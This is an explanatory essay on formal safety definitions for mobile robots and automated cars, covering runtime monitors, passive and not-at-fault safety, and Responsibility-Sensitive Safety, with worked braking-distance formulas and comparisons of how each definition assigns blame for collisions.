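A robot that stopped after one push and never moved again would be of little use, so it should also be able to recover. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes several ways to make a controller do this. A k-resilient controller keeps its full guarantees through up to k violations of the safety assumptions, as long as it then has enough time without violations to recover. With k = 1, a robot would have to cope with one shove and carry on, but two shoves in quick succession could release it from its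 guarantees. If making the controller more resilient to violations of one assumption makes it less resilient to violations of another, the designer can use the method to see the possible trade-offs.

Recovery transitions are a more limited approach. The designer takes a finished controller and adds responses to violations wherever these don't endanger its ability to meet its guarantees later. The controller doesn't plan ahead to survive as many violations as possible.

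Robust synthesis allows the robot to violate its guarantee slightly when the environment violates its assumption slightly. One measure is the number of time steps each side spends in violation. If the robot were allowed two steps of violation for each step by the environment, a person who stood in its way for three steps would excuse at most six. This count treats a step of light contact the same as a step of crushing contact unless the designer weights them differently. It also cannot measure violations of liveness properties.

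Sometimes no strategy can guarantee success, as when a person pursues the robot down a corridor. A program that considers only the worst case then rates backing away and standing still as equal. Most people would prefer that the robot back away, because the pursuer may give up. One strategy is said to dominate another if it succeeds against every behaviour the other can handle and at least one more. Backing away doesn't dominate standing still, because somebody might chase only robots that retreat. Choosing between them therefore requires some view of which people the robot is likely to meet.

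### Detecting a broken assumption

A fallback triggered by a violation is useful only if the robot detects the violation. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) turn their proofs into runtime monitors, programs that run on the real robot and check whether the proofs' conditions still hold.

The assumption that nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres per second is easy to monitor in principle, but measurement error can hide some violations. If a sensor measures a person's position every 100 milliseconds, a person who keeps to the limit moves at most 16 cm between measurements. Suppose each measurement may be wrong by up to 2 cm, so the calculated distance may be wrong by up to 4 cm. To avoid false alarms, the monitor must raise an alarm only when the calculated distance exceeds 20 cm. It is then certain to detect only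 people who moved more than 24 cm, which means faster than 2.4 metres per second. Someone moving at 2 metres per second violates the assumption but may go undetected.

A punch is well above that threshold but may land before the monitor detects it. An elite boxer's fist, moving at 5.6 metres per second, covers half a metre in about 90 milliseconds, possibly between two measurements. In that case the monitor cannot stop the blow, but it can still trigger the fallback.

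No monitor can detect that a liveness assumption has failed. A designer who wants an alarm when the person in cell 5 doesn't leave has to set a deadline, such as 20 minutes. The alarm would only show that the person is still there. The monitor would also have to record the robot's position to show whether the robot was in the way.

In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2021) argue that stating assumptions about people explicitly exposes the limits of a guarantee and helps designers build systems that degrade gracefully. When a monitor detects a deviation from these assumptions, it can shut the robot down or switch it to a safe mode. The right choice depends on the task. One of their examples is a rehabilitation robot that keeps a patient upright, where cutting the power because the patient moved unexpectedly could make the patient fall.

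A monitor can also alert a human operator. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes a method for semi-automatic cars and aircraft that first computes how a hostile environment could make the controller fail. While the vehicle is running, the program compares the environment's behavior with that strategy. If the environment is following the strategy, the program alerts the operator at least a set number of steps before a failure could occur. Otherwise it gives no alert. This avoids treating everyone nearby as an attacker, but the operator has to be available and quick enough to take over.

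Assumptions about people may also become less accurate with time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that as people get used to machines, they grow less cautious and keep less distance from them. An assumption that held for every worker in the first week may fail daily a year later, even if nobody means to provoke or attack the robot. A monitor that records near-violations as well as violations would give the designer a chance to revise the assumption before somebody gets hurt.

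## Blaming whoever was moving: passive safety and not-at-fault motion

Passive safety assumes only that nobody moves faster than a set speed, so that is all a monitor has to check about people. In exchange, it doesn't guarantee collision-free motion, only that the robot will be stationary whenever a collision happens. Since the other party is then the only one moving, the definition also works as a rule for who is responsible.

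### From inevitable collisions to braking in time

*Inevitable Collision States* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) discusses states in which a robot can no longer avoid a collision. A robot can enter one well before it touches anything. Suppose it drives at 1.5 metres per second towards a wall too wide to steer around, and can slow by at most 2 metres per second each second. It needs 0.56 metres to stop, so half a metre from the wall it is already too late to avoid hitting it. A robot that never enters such a state never collides, provided its planner knows how everything around it will move.

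A robot among people doesn't know this, so Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi used braking inevitable collision states, from which the robot cannot stop before something hits it, however it brakes. Collisions after it has stopped don't count, so the planner needs to look ahead only as far as the robot's stopping time. The robot in the example stops in 0.75 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres. The robot can often find a path even if it allows for every direction the person might take.

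Bouraine and colleagues call the resulting guarantee passive motion safety. Mitsch and colleagues credit this definition, and a stricter "friendly" one, to *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2009). Mitsch and colleagues then proved both properties for a model that includes the robot's physical movement, which Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi had considered only in simulation.

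### Four ways to divide the duties

Mitsch and colleagues propose counting a robot as safe if "no collision can ever happen where the robot is to blame". They proved four versions of this property for wheeled robots that drive forwards along arcs.

| Definition | The robot's duty | Assumption about obstacles | If a person strikes the robot deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Never touch a stationary obstacle | They never move | The person has broken the assumption, so the proof doesn't apply |
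| Passive safety | Touch nothing while moving | They never exceed a speed V | The robot is stationary and not responsible, unless the person exceeds V, in which case the proof doesn't apply |
| Passive friendly safety | Meet passive safety and leave others room to stop | They also react within a time τ and can brake at a rate of at least b_o | The person had room to stop and is responsible |
| Passive orientation safety | Touch nothing visible while moving, and be able to stop within the visible area | They never exceed V | From the front, as for passive safety; from outside the robot's view, the person is responsible even if the robot is moving |

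Passive safety has a short formula. If v is the robot's speed, p_r its position and p_o the position of an obstacle, the requirement is

v ≠ 0 → ‖p_r − p_o‖ > 0

which means that whenever the robot is moving, there is some distance between it and the obstacle. A stationary robot satisfies the formula whatever touches it. If every robot and every person kept to this rule, nothing would ever collide, because a collision needs at least one party in motion.

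Under the formula, the robot is not responsible if someone walks up, waits for it to stop and then punches it. It would be responsible under the sample rule that Cheng and colleagues proposed, because its sensors could detect the person coming.

### The distance a passively safe robot needs

To be stationary in time, the robot has to start braking early enough. Let b be its braking rate, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions by its controller. The robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle exceeds

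v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(A·ε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The robot takes v/b seconds to brake to a standstill and covers v²/(2b) in that time, while an obstacle heading straight for it covers V·v/b. A gap larger than the sum of these distances would be enough if the robot braked at once. But the controller may not make another decision for ε seconds, and in the worst case the robot accelerates all that time. The robot then covers εv + Aε²/2 before it brakes, and the obstacle covers εV. Because the robot has gained speed, it also takes longer to stop, which adds A/b times the sum of these last two distances.

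Here are the values for a robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 2 and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, and decides every 0.1 seconds:

| Term | People move at up to 1.6 m/s | People move at up to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| v²/(2b) | 0.56 m | 0.56 m |
| V·v/b | 1.20 m | 3.75 m |
| (A/b + 1)(A·ε²/2 + ε(v + V)) | 0.47 m | 0.98 m |
| Total | about 2.2 m | about 5.3 m |

Working through the worst case step by step gives the same result. The robot accelerates for 0.1 seconds, reaches 1.6 metres per second and then brakes for 0.8 seconds. In these 0.9 seconds it covers about 0.8 metres, and a person walking towards it covers 1.44 metres.

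Mitsch and colleagues' proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no permitted step can make false. In this case, a moving robot is always more than v²/(2b) + V·v/b from every obstacle, so it can still stop in time if it brakes now. Suppose a walking person is just over 2.235 metres away, the unrounded total in the table, and the robot accelerates for one full cycle. Their combined movement shortens the distance by 0.315 metres, leaving just over 1.92 metres. At the robot's new speed of 1.6 metres per second, the invariant requires more than 1.92 metres. If the person had started at 2.235 metres or closer, the robot would not have been allowed to accelerate. It may always brake, and braking keeps the invariant true.

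KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous movement, checked the proof. The result holds for all parameter values as long as the robot has working brakes and a limit on its reaction time. Other versions of the proof cover people who change direction between the robot's decisions, any number of obstacles with different speed limits, and imperfect equipment. If the robot knows its own position only to within 10 cm, the required distance grows by 10 cm. If a slippery floor could halve its braking force, the required distance from a walking person grows from 2.2 to about 4.2 metres.

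The test is also stricter than necessary because, to simplify the arithmetic, it surrounds the robot with a square instead of a circle. A person on the diagonal may therefore count as too close at a distance up to 41% greater than the formula gives.

All this makes robots slow in tight spaces. Mitsch and colleagues consider a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared and decides every 0.05 seconds. In a corridor where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away, it can drive at 1.48 metres per second if nothing else moves, but only at 0.77 if obstacles can move at 1 metre per second. In a doorway, with obstacles 0.25 metres away, its speed falls from 0.61 to 0.12 metres per second. Another robot, with stronger brakes but a slower controller, cannot go through the doorway at all if obstacles can move at 2 metres per second. (Designers should use the formula and not the paper's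 list of minimum distances for moving obstacles, which repeats the figures for stationary ones. In the first case on the list, the formula gives 1.70 metres where the paper prints 0.61.)

A robot that never moved would satisfy passive safety. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved that a safe robot can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. These proofs need further assumptions about other agents, for example that they may make the robot wait by crossing its path but will not block it indefinitely.

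### An attacker who runs faster than the limit

Suppose the designer has set V at 1.6 metres per second. The robot is moving at 1.5 when somebody 2.3 metres away starts running straight at it at 5 metres per second. This is more than the required 2.2 metres, so the controller may still let the robot accelerate. If it does so for a full cycle, the two collide after about 0.36 seconds. The robot has begun to brake by then, but it is still moving at 1.1 metres per second and would have needed 0.9 seconds to stop.

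A quicker controller would not have helped, because even if the robot had braked from the first instant, it would have needed 0.75 seconds to stop, and the attacker covers 2.3 metres in 0.46 seconds.

By the passive-safety formula, the robot has failed because it touched somebody while moving. But the theorem guarantees the formula only if nobody exceeds V, and the attacker did. The attacker is responsible if we ask who broke a rule, as Cheng and colleagues suggested, but both parties are responsible if we ask who was moving. The two methods agree only as long as people stay within V.

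The designer could set V at 5 metres per second to cover this attacker. The robot could then keep going at no more than about 0.55 metres per second when anyone was 2.3 metres away, even if that person was standing still. It would therefore lose most of its speed near everyone else in order to guard against a rare attacker.

### Stopping where others cannot avoid the robot

Passive safety has a worse problem, which Mitsch and colleagues point out themselves. It lets a robot "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places". A delivery robot could roll out in front of a cyclist and stop a few centimetres from the front wheel. Under the definition, the robot is not responsible for the collision because it was stationary when the cyclist hit it, even though the cyclist could not avoid hitting it.

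Passive friendly safety closes this loophole by requiring the robot to leave others room to stop. An obstacle that moves at V and takes a time τ to react covers τV before it begins to brake, and another V²/(2b_o) while braking. The robot has to add both to its own safety distance:

V²/(2b_o) + τV

Suppose people react within half a second and can slow down by at least 2 metres per second each second. For someone walking at 1.6 metres per second, the extra distance is 0.64 + 0.80 = 1.44 metres, and the total for the robot in the example rises from 2.2 to about 3.7 metres. For someone moving at 5 metres per second, the extra distance is 6.25 + 2.5 = 8.75 metres, and the total is about 14 metres, which may be feasible on a wide path but not in most buildings.

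The proof also has to treat the robot and the obstacle differently. Every possible run of the robot must be safe, because nobody knows which one will happen. The obstacle needs only at least one possible run in which it stops without a collision, because it decides whether to stop. Mitsch and colleagues had to limit the obstacle's ability to brake, or this requirement would have been trivial. In their simpler model, the obstacle could change speed instantly, so it could have avoided any collision by stopping immediately.

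Under this definition, the obstacle is responsible if it had room to stop and didn't. This seems right when someone strikes the robot deliberately, and it is a better reason for clearing the robot than the fact that it was stationary. But the same rule applies to a small child, or to someone who walks into the robot while looking at a phone, because they also had room to stop. The definition assumes that people see the robot and try to stop, and it cannot distinguish those who chose not to from those who didn't notice.

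### Responsibility limited to what the robot sees

The definitions so far require the robot to watch in every direction, so a robot without rear sensors cannot meet them. If somebody walks close behind a passively safe robot, it has to stop, even if it could drive away. Passive orientation safety makes the robot responsible only for what it can see when it chooses a curve.

The robot must also be able to stop before it leaves the area it can currently see, because something might be standing just outside. On a curve of radius r, with a field of view of angle γ (in radians), the robot reaches the edge of this area after travelling γr. The robot in the example needs up to 0.8 metres to stop, so with a 90-degree field of view it must not take curves with a radius below about half a metre. Halving the field of view doubles this minimum radius.

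Under this definition, a robot is no longer at fault just because it was moving. Someone who runs up from behind and hits a moving robot is responsible for the collision. The definition suits roads with marked lanes, where others can tell which way a vehicle is going and what its driver or sensors can see.

It can also make each party to a collision responsible from the other's point of view. Mitsch and colleagues describe two robots that drive side by side, see only a narrow area in front of them and collide when their paths cross. Each robot counts as an obstacle that came from outside the other's field of view, and is therefore responsible from the other's point of view. According to the paper, this cannot happen if both robots see the full 180 degrees in front of them, but the definition doesn't require such a wide view. Fitting a narrower sensor makes a robot clumsier but also responsible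 for fewer collisions.

### Planners that are never at fault

Motion-planning researchers have turned passive safety into a label for the robot, "not-at-fault". *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car on a motorway, where any surrounding driver could deliberately cause a collision. The paper therefore defines a robot as not-at-fault whenever it is stationary or isn't touching any obstacle.

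In this method, every plan ends with the robot braking to a standstill. While the robot carries out one plan, the planner has half a second to find the next. If it doesn't find one, the robot follows the old plan's braking, which the planner has already checked. To check a plan, the planner uses a precomputed set that contains every position the robot could occupy at each moment, allowing for steering errors. It accepts the plan only if this set never overlaps with the predicted positions of the obstacles.

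The robot has to see far enough for this to work. If a plan lasts t_f seconds, planning takes τ_plan seconds, the robot and an obstacle can approach each other at a combined speed v_rel, and the robot's position estimate may be wrong by e, the sensor range must be at least

(t_f + τ_plan)·v_rel + 2e

A robot needs a sensing range of about 8 metres if it moves at 1.5 metres per second among people walking at 1.6, makes two-second plans, takes half a second to plan and has a position error of 10 cm. Vaskov and colleagues proved that a robot with sufficient range that starts with a not-at-fault plan is never at fault afterwards, provided that each obstacle always stays within the area the robot has predicted for it.

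*REFINE* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definition with a more detailed model of a car. It simulates 1,000 one-kilometre stretches of three-lane motorway, each with up to 24 moving and 5 stationary vehicles. The table compares both methods with others in simulation.

| Simulated vehicle | Planner | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segway | Vaskov and colleagues | 0% | 100% |
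| Segway | State lattice | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| Small electric vehicle | Vaskov and colleagues | 0% | 90.7% |
| Small electric vehicle | State lattice | 17.2% | 77.3% |
| Car on a motorway | Liu and colleagues | 0% | 83% |
| Car on a motorway | Model predictive control | 29% | 68% |

The state-lattice planner chooses from a fixed network of possible movements, with no guarantee that the robot will follow them exactly. Vaskov and colleagues enlarged the obstacles in its map until it collided in fewer than 10% of trials with the Segway and fewer than 20% with the electric vehicle, so its collision rates partly reflect how much they enlarged the obstacles. On trials that both planners completed, the Segway was faster with the state lattice, averaging 1.37 metres per second compared with 1.17 with the new method. The model predictive planner on the motorway checks for collisions only at separate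 moments, and it took 41 seconds on average to find a plan, while the other planners were allowed three.

Vaskov and colleagues counted only at-fault collisions for the Segway and the electric vehicle, so the zero counts do not rule out an obstacle running into a stationary robot. Their tests on the real vehicles used virtual obstacles, so nobody could run into the robots.

The "not-at-fault" label is also stricter on moving robots than its name suggests. If another driver deliberately rams a moving car on Vaskov and colleagues' motorway, the rammed car isn't "not-at-fault", because it was moving when it touched an obstacle. The theorem avoids this case only because it assumes correct predictions. Prediction was easy in Liu and colleagues' simulated traffic because every other vehicle kept to its lane and initial speed.

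### Is a stationary robot innocent?

Liu and colleagues' car failed to reach its goal in 17% of the simulations. Each time, it stopped on the motorway and the simulation ended, which they recorded as a safe stop. If the simulation had continued, any car coming up behind in the same lane would have hit it, because the other vehicles never changed speed or lane. The stationary car would still have been not-at-fault under the definition.

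The researchers know about this problem but keep the basic definition. Liu and colleagues mention a variant in which the car must leave surrounding vehicles enough time to stop, but they don't adopt it, for simplicity. Vaskov and colleagues set a similar variant aside because it would require assumptions about other people's reaction times or rationality. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions*, Michaux, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the planning calculations more suitable for dense traffic and proved again that the car is never at fault. They concede that stopping may be unsafe and suggest that the car could be required to end up in an invariant set, a set of states that it can remain in safely. The proofs therefore cover a definition that permits a stop in the fast lane, and the stricter variants remain possible additions.

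The not-at-fault label has a further weakness for robot arms. Vaskov and colleagues model the robot as a rigid body in a plane, so the whole robot is either moving or stationary. An arm's elbow may swing while its base is fixed, so an arm should count as stationary only when every joint has stopped. Even then, it may do harm by staying where it is. Suppose an arm presses somebody's hand against a table and then stops. It was at fault when it touched the hand, but once it stops, it counts as not-at-fault again, even though the person needs it to move away.

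It is unclear what "stationary" means for a two-legged robot. A wheeled robot with its brakes on usually stays where it is, but a standing two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to balance, and a hard enough shove makes it fall. Suppose somebody shoves a 1.7-metre-tall robot and it topples onto a bystander. If it falls like a rigid pole, its head is moving at about 4.5 metres per second when it is a metre above the floor.

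If somebody else sets a robot moving and it touches a bystander, passive safety blames the robot, because it was moving at the time of contact. We could instead count the robot as stationary if its controller had not commanded it to go anywhere. But then it would never be responsible for falling on people, even if a better controller could easily have kept it upright.

The proofs don't resolve this. In Mitsch and colleagues' model, the robot's speed changes only through its own acceleration and braking, so the model doesn't cover a robot that is shoved. A monitor could detect the unexpected movement, but the usual response is to stop the robot, and a falling robot can't stop.

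The International Organization for Standardization has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. A rule that assigned responsibility for falls would have to specify how hard a shove the robot must withstand, and how far it must stay from bystanders in case someone shoves it harder. A distance that covered any fall would be at least the robot's height in every direction, which is too far for the robot to hand someone a tool.

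## How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety decides who is responsible

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), responsibility depends on what each driver did after the cars came too close to each other. If it depended only on who was moving, a car could stop in the fast lane and whoever ran into it would be to blame. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed the model at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

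In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an action is absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. A car in the middle of a busy motorway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides, cannot guarantee this, because it has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. Every motorway with more than two lanes leads to this position, so a car that had to avoid it would have to stay parked. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident and is careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

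They also doubt that test driving could show a car to be safe enough. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. A self-driving car that was a thousand times safer would have one per billion hours, which is about 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. A car with that rate would still have a 37% chance of finishing a billion hours without a fatal accident, so the test might not distinguish it from a car that never has one. The test would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

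RSS is therefore a set of rules that one can check by calculation. It puts numbers on a principle from negligence law, the duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they might harm others. The rules should match human judgement and be easy to verify. They should also leave the car some agility, since a car that waited for a perfect gap at every lane change would block traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from five common-sense rules:

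1. Don't hit another car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

### The distance behind another car

The rear car is not always responsible for a rear-end collision, though most drivers would say it is. When two cars crawl up a hill, for example, the front one may roll back into the one behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore begin with the distance that the rear car should keep, and at first they assume that nobody drives backwards.

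The distance is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision in the worst case the model allows. In that case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking in the model. The rear car accelerates at a_max during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking the model allows for it, until it stops.

Because b_min is smaller than b_max, the cars are closest either at the very start or after both have stopped. Once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap keeps shrinking. The initial gap therefore has to exceed the difference between the two stopping distances. If the rear car's speed is v_r, it covers v_r·ρ + a_max·ρ²/2 before it brakes. By then its speed is v_r + a_max·ρ, so it needs another (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/(2b_min) to stop. The front car, at speed v_f, needs v_f²/(2b_max). The minimum safe distance is

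v_r·ρ + a_max·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here is the calculation for two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2, minimum braking of 4 and maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared:

| Part | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car during the response time | 20 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5²/2 | 10.25 m |
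| Rear car while braking from 21 m/s | 21²/(2 × 4) | 55.13 m |
| Front car while braking, subtracted | 20²/(2 × 8) | 25.00 m |
| Minimum safe distance | | about 40.4 m |

The front car stops after 2.5 seconds and the rear car after 5.75. If the front car were driving at 30 metres per second, the rear car would need to keep only about 9 metres away, because the front car would take longer to stop. The rear car would need to keep 65 metres away from a stationary car.

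With the same figures for the rear car, and other cars limited to 20 metres per second, passive safety would require a distance of about 180 metres, because the car in front might turn round and drive straight at the one behind. RSS requires only 40 metres because it assumes that the car in front won't do this.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that the derivation depends on b_min being smaller than b_max. Swapping the two values in the example would make the formula give zero. But the rear car would gain about 1.9 metres on the front car before slowing to the same speed, so it would hit a car one metre ahead.

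If two cars drive towards each other, both have to brake, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. With the same figures for each car, this is about 131 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would require the car going the wrong way along the lane to brake harder. This case also covers a driver who suddenly reverses into a parking space, so the driver behind is not automatically responsible.

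### When danger begins

Two cars side by side are much too close by the formula for following, but they are in no danger as long as each stays in its lane. RSS therefore measures distance along the lane and across it separately. The sideways distance is safe if both cars could accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways, and still end up at least a small margin μ apart. For cars that aren't moving apart, it is

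μ + D(u₁) + D(u₂), where D(u) = u·ρ + a_lat·ρ²/2 + (u + a_lat·ρ)²/(2b_lat)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the speeds at which the two cars move towards each other, and a_lat and b_lat are the limits on sideways acceleration and braking. Suppose a_lat is 0.2 and b_lat is 0.8 metres per second squared, μ is 10 cm and the response time is still half a second. Two cars that drive perfectly straight need about 16 cm between them. If one drifts towards the other at 1 metre per second, they need 1.4 metres.

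The situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. The danger threshold time is the moment when the current danger began, which is when the one distance that was still safe became too short. This distance determines the proper response:

- If the following distance was the last to become too short, the rear car may accelerate at up to a_max during the response time. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.
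- If the sideways distance was the last to become too short, both cars must keep their sideways acceleration within a_lat during the response time. Each must then brake sideways at b_lat or harder until it has stopped drifting, and must not move towards the other after that.

Whoever doesn't comply with the proper response is responsible for the accident.

The verdict therefore depends on how the danger began. Suppose a blue car drives straight ahead at 20 metres per second. A red car in the next lane moves in front of it at the same speed, then slows down, and the blue car hits it from behind.

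| | Red moves over 10 m ahead of blue | Red moves over 50 m ahead of blue |
|---|---|---|
| Before red moves over | The following distance is too short, but the sideways distance is safe | Both distances are safe |
| Danger begins | When red comes too close sideways | When red slows down and the following distance becomes too short |
| Proper response | Red stops moving sideways; blue already drives straight | Blue brakes at 4 m/s² or more after at most 0.5 s |
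| Who is responsible | Red, which carried on into blue's lane | Blue, if it failed to brake |

At the moment of impact, the two collisions may look exactly the same. A rule about rear-end collisions would blame blue for both, and passive safety would blame every car that was still moving. (In the left-hand column, blue may also have a duty to brake under the fifth rule, which adds to the basic response described here.)

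Under RSS, a car that stops in the fast lane for no reason is not responsible for being hit from behind, as long as it brakes no harder than b_max. Unlike passive safety, RSS requires the cars behind to keep far enough away to stop.

At junctions, RSS gives one route priority. A car on the other route is at a safe distance if it could still stop before entering the junction, which takes about 20 metres at 10 metres per second with the figures above. If it comes too close, it has to brake, while a car on the priority route may drive on normally. But priority doesn't entitle a driver to hit a car that is already in the way. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a car is stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red. An approaching driver with a green light and enough room to stop must stop.

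In car parks and other places without lanes, the model compares the sets of paths that each car could take if it braked or drove on. It also has rules for pedestrians and hidden road users.

### Why nobody collides if everybody responds properly

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction in their proof and consider two cars at a time. They show that the cars start out safe and cannot collide between one safe moment and the next.

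The situation isn't dangerous when the first of the two cars sets off, because a stationary car must not start driving into danger. As long as the situation stays safe, the cars can't collide, because they can touch only if they are too close both along the lane and across it. If it becomes dangerous, it does so when the cars are at the minimum safe distance, which is just enough for them to avoid each other if both respond properly. They then either get back to a safe distance, where the same argument applies again, or stop approaching each other and never collide.

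On a motorway, a car has duties to many others at once. The proof would fail if these duties conflicted, so the model lets each car calculate its duty to every other car separately and then obey the strictest limit. For example, a car may have to brake at no less than 4 metres per second squared for the car in front and no more than 8 for the car behind. Any braking between 4 and 8 satisfies both duties.

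A small change to the rules could make them conflict. Suppose a car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind. If the car in front braked at the same moment, the first car would have to accelerate and brake at once. To resolve this, a planner would have to consider all the vehicles together, which would require much more computation and a different proof.

### What happens when somebody doesn't

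The theorem rules out collisions only if every driver follows the rules. Suppose the two cars in the example are 40.4 metres apart and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. It stops after 20 metres instead of 25. The rear car responds properly but still hits it at about 6 metres per second, and the front car is responsible. Similarly, the boxed-in car on the motorway can follow every rule and still get hit.

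Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, split the safety argument into two claims: that no collision happens if all vehicles follow the rules, and that all vehicles do follow them. They prove only the first. They consider the second realistic because the rules are simple enough to impose through contracts and standards, and require little of pedestrians beyond common sense, such as not jumping onto a motorway. This reasoning is more convincing for cars whose makers build in the rules than for human drivers. Hasuo calls it unrealistic to expect RSS to end traffic accidents, since other vehicles may not follow it.

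If every road user is visible, the theorem implies that at least one of two colliding cars broke the proper response. It doesn't imply that only one did. If two cars meet head-on in a single lane and neither brakes, both are responsible. RSS thus has an answer for the case that Cheng and colleagues' footnotes left undecided, in which both sides break their rules. (After a collision with a hidden road user, it may be that neither party is clearly responsible.)

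A driver can also contribute to an accident between two other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, give the example of a driver who brakes repeatedly, making the car behind brake too, until a third car runs into the second. They translated the first three common-sense rules into deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, but left out the rules on visibility and on avoiding accidents because they found them too vague. In their logic, a car brings about an accident between two others if it could refrain from doing so and does not. They conclude that RSS allows a car to facilitate such accidents, since the car has to consider only its own distance from each other car.

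The formal argument doesn't cover everything in the example. In this logic, a driver brings about an outcome by choosing an action that guarantees it whatever anyone else does. Repeated braking doesn't guarantee the accident, because if nobody braked harder than b_max, the third car would have avoided the collision by responding properly. RSS therefore holds the third driver responsible, which seems right, but it also clears the first driver completely, and that is harder to accept.

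Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also found the right-of-way rule difficult to state exactly. One version requires a car either to stay out of the junction or to have everyone's permission to enter. A car that slides into the junction on a wet road can no longer stay out, so this version obliges it to make everybody else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced this version with a duty not to proceed without right of way, plus a duty on the group to let somebody go, since otherwise everyone might wait forever.

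### Checking the distance by computer

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, formalised RSS in KeYmaera X, the successor to the prover that Mitsch and colleagues had used for passive safety. They proved that two cars in one lane never collide if both respond properly, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. For cars driving in the same direction, the invariant is that the rear car would still stop behind the front car if the rear braked at b_min and the front at b_max.

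They also proved that the distances are as short as possible, because if they were any shorter, the rules would permit a run that ends in a collision. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenarios, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. Both claims can be true because the formula is exact for a worst case that may rarely happen. In the example, if the rear car reacted instantly and braked as hard as the front car, it would need almost no gap. *ScenePilot* drops the reaction delay from the formula to look for situations that are unsafe under RSS but a car could still physically escape.

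To extend these results from the model to a car's software, Strauss and Mitsch developed a way to prove that a specific controller stays within the RSS limits and to translate it into Python without losing the guarantee. They also generated monitors from the model. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm before the cars collided, early enough that the proper response would have prevented the collision. It also identified the condition that the controller had broken, which is information needed to assign responsibility under RSS.

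Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways movement for future work. Their proofs don't transfer to it easily, because a car has to stop before it can reverse but can drift left and then right without stopping. The proofs therefore support the verdict on a car that follows too closely, but not on one that cuts in.

Their proofs also assume that the cars start at a safe distance. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves that two cars in a single lane keep a minimum distance apart. It also excludes starting states in which a crash is unavoidable, because no controller could guarantee safety from them. If another car cuts in 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the rear car no longer meets Strauss and Mitsch's starting condition, so their theorem doesn't cover it, even if it responds perfectly from that moment.

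### Rules for whole manoeuvres

Hasuo describes an RSS rule as a pair (C, P). C is a condition, such as one on following distance, that a car can check from current positions and speeds, and P is the proper response. A safety proof must show that carrying out P from any moment when C is true will not lead to a collision, assuming that other cars behave responsibly. A responsibility proof must show that P respects the five common-sense rules, so that other drivers can make the same assumption about this car.

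For the rule on following another car, Hasuo proves the safety requirement, that the cars don't collide, but argues only informally for the responsibility requirement, because the common-sense rules have no exact definitions. The argument is that a car that never collides has obeyed the rules against hitting others from behind and against avoidable accidents, and that the other three rules don't apply on a single lane. Whether a proper response is responsible driving in the ordinary sense therefore remains a matter of judgement.

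A car can also follow every rule and still fail to reach its destination. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) gives the example of a car that has to change lanes and stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. Avoiding collisions is necessary but not enough, because the car might drive past that place while waiting for a gap in traffic.

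*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022) adds the goal to the rule. It uses a logic with statements of the form

{A} α {B} : S

which mean that if A is true at the start, the manoeuvre α finishes with B true, and S is true throughout. In ordinary RSS, A is the safe distance, α is the proper response and S is the absence of collisions. B can now be a goal, such as having stopped at the right place on the shoulder.

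The manoeuvre is planned backwards, starting with the positions and speeds from which the last step would succeed. Reaching one of these becomes the goal of the step before, and the process repeats back to the first step. If the car meets the resulting condition when it sets out and others follow the rules, it will reach the shoulder without a collision. In experiments, cars using these rules avoided collisions and reached their goals.

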